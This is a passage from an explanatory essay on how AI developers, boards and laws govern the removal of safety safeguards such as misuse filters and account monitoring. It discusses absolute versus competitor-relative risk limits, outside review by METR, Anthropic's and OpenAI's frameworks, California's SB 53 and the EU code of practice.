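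Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would take part of this decision away from companies. His late-2026 proposal would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they considered the risk unacceptable.

Until such a law exists, a board can at least set the limit before it sees any proposal, publish the limit, and require the same approval to raise it as to exceed it. Someone outside the company should then check the calculation. That person needs access to the risk model and the test records, must be free to publish a disagreement, and must have no financial interest in the result.

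A review from November 2026 shows how far such a check can currently go. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a private version of one of its risk reports and extensive internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, while Anthropic had not concluded that they had.

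Anthropic could redact confidential information from the published review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any conclusion depended on the redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceding that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have helped others speed up. A developer removing a safeguard has a similar reason not to publish which attacks get past the filter. The developer can usually publish the failure probabilities and the calculation, because they are much less useful to an attacker.

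### Should the limit depend on competitors?

A limit of 0.001 a year is absolute, since it applies regardless of what other companies do. A developer could instead ask how much the removal adds to the risk that other AI systems already pose.

Suppose a rival offers an equally capable system with the same refusal training and filter but no monitoring. An attacker stopped by monitoring could switch to the rival's system and succeed there. If every such attacker did so, dropping monitoring would not increase the total risk in the world, although more of that risk would come from the developer's own system.

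Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The current version describes a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

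The relative measure has the same defect as a ratio, because the riskier the other systems are, the better any removal looks. If five developers have identical systems, each with a baseline risk of 0.0005 a year, each can justify dropping its monitoring by saying that this adds only 16% to the combined risk of 0.0025. If all five drop it, the combined risk rises by 80%.

Outside opinion on Anthropic's change was divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's failings, which includes the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop.

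The case for an absolute limit is stronger when a developer is deciding whether to remove a single safeguard than when it is deciding whether to pause. A pause might make the developer fall behind the frontier, whereas keeping account monitoring costs $5 million a year in the example. The argument that attackers would move to a rival's system also depends on facts the developer can't easily establish, such as whether that system is as capable. The argument no longer holds once the rival adds monitoring, so a developer that still relies on it should commit in advance to restoring its own monitoring if that happens.

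Anthropic's policy contains some protection against misuse of the argument. The company must acknowledge a significant absolute risk in its risk reports, even if its own contribution is relatively small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

### What company frameworks and the law require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, is strictest about chemical and biological weapons. For these, Anthropic says the details of its protections may change but that it will maintain "equally or more robust measures". It could therefore replace a filter with a better one, but couldn't drop the filter if that left the system weaker. The policy doesn't define how to compare robustness, so people could disagree about whether a better filter makes up for less monitoring.

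Anthropic's promise about safeguards in general is weaker. Once a risk report has described a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes. For lasting changes, but not temporary ones, it should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that they don't significantly increase the risk. The next report must discuss the change and its effect on overall risk. Since reports appear every three to six months, the public may learn of a removal months after it happened.

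Outside review is required only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, though the trust can request a review at any time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic didn't consider its newest released model to have crossed it.

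OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, describes the safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was preparing another version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both its published framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice. When it published this document, OpenAI (2026) noted that the *Preparedness Framework* also contains internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

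The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't require a calculation when a developer withdraws a safeguard.

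Under the EU code, a developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. Removing a safeguard that the argument relied on could undermine it in this way. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

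None of these documents sets a numerical limit on the increase in risk. How easily a developer can remove a safeguard also depends on how precisely its framework describes it. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will review flagged accounts within a day, it can't drop account monitoring without changing the framework and explaining why. If it promises only "appropriate monitoring", it may be able to drop most of that monitoring without changing the framework.
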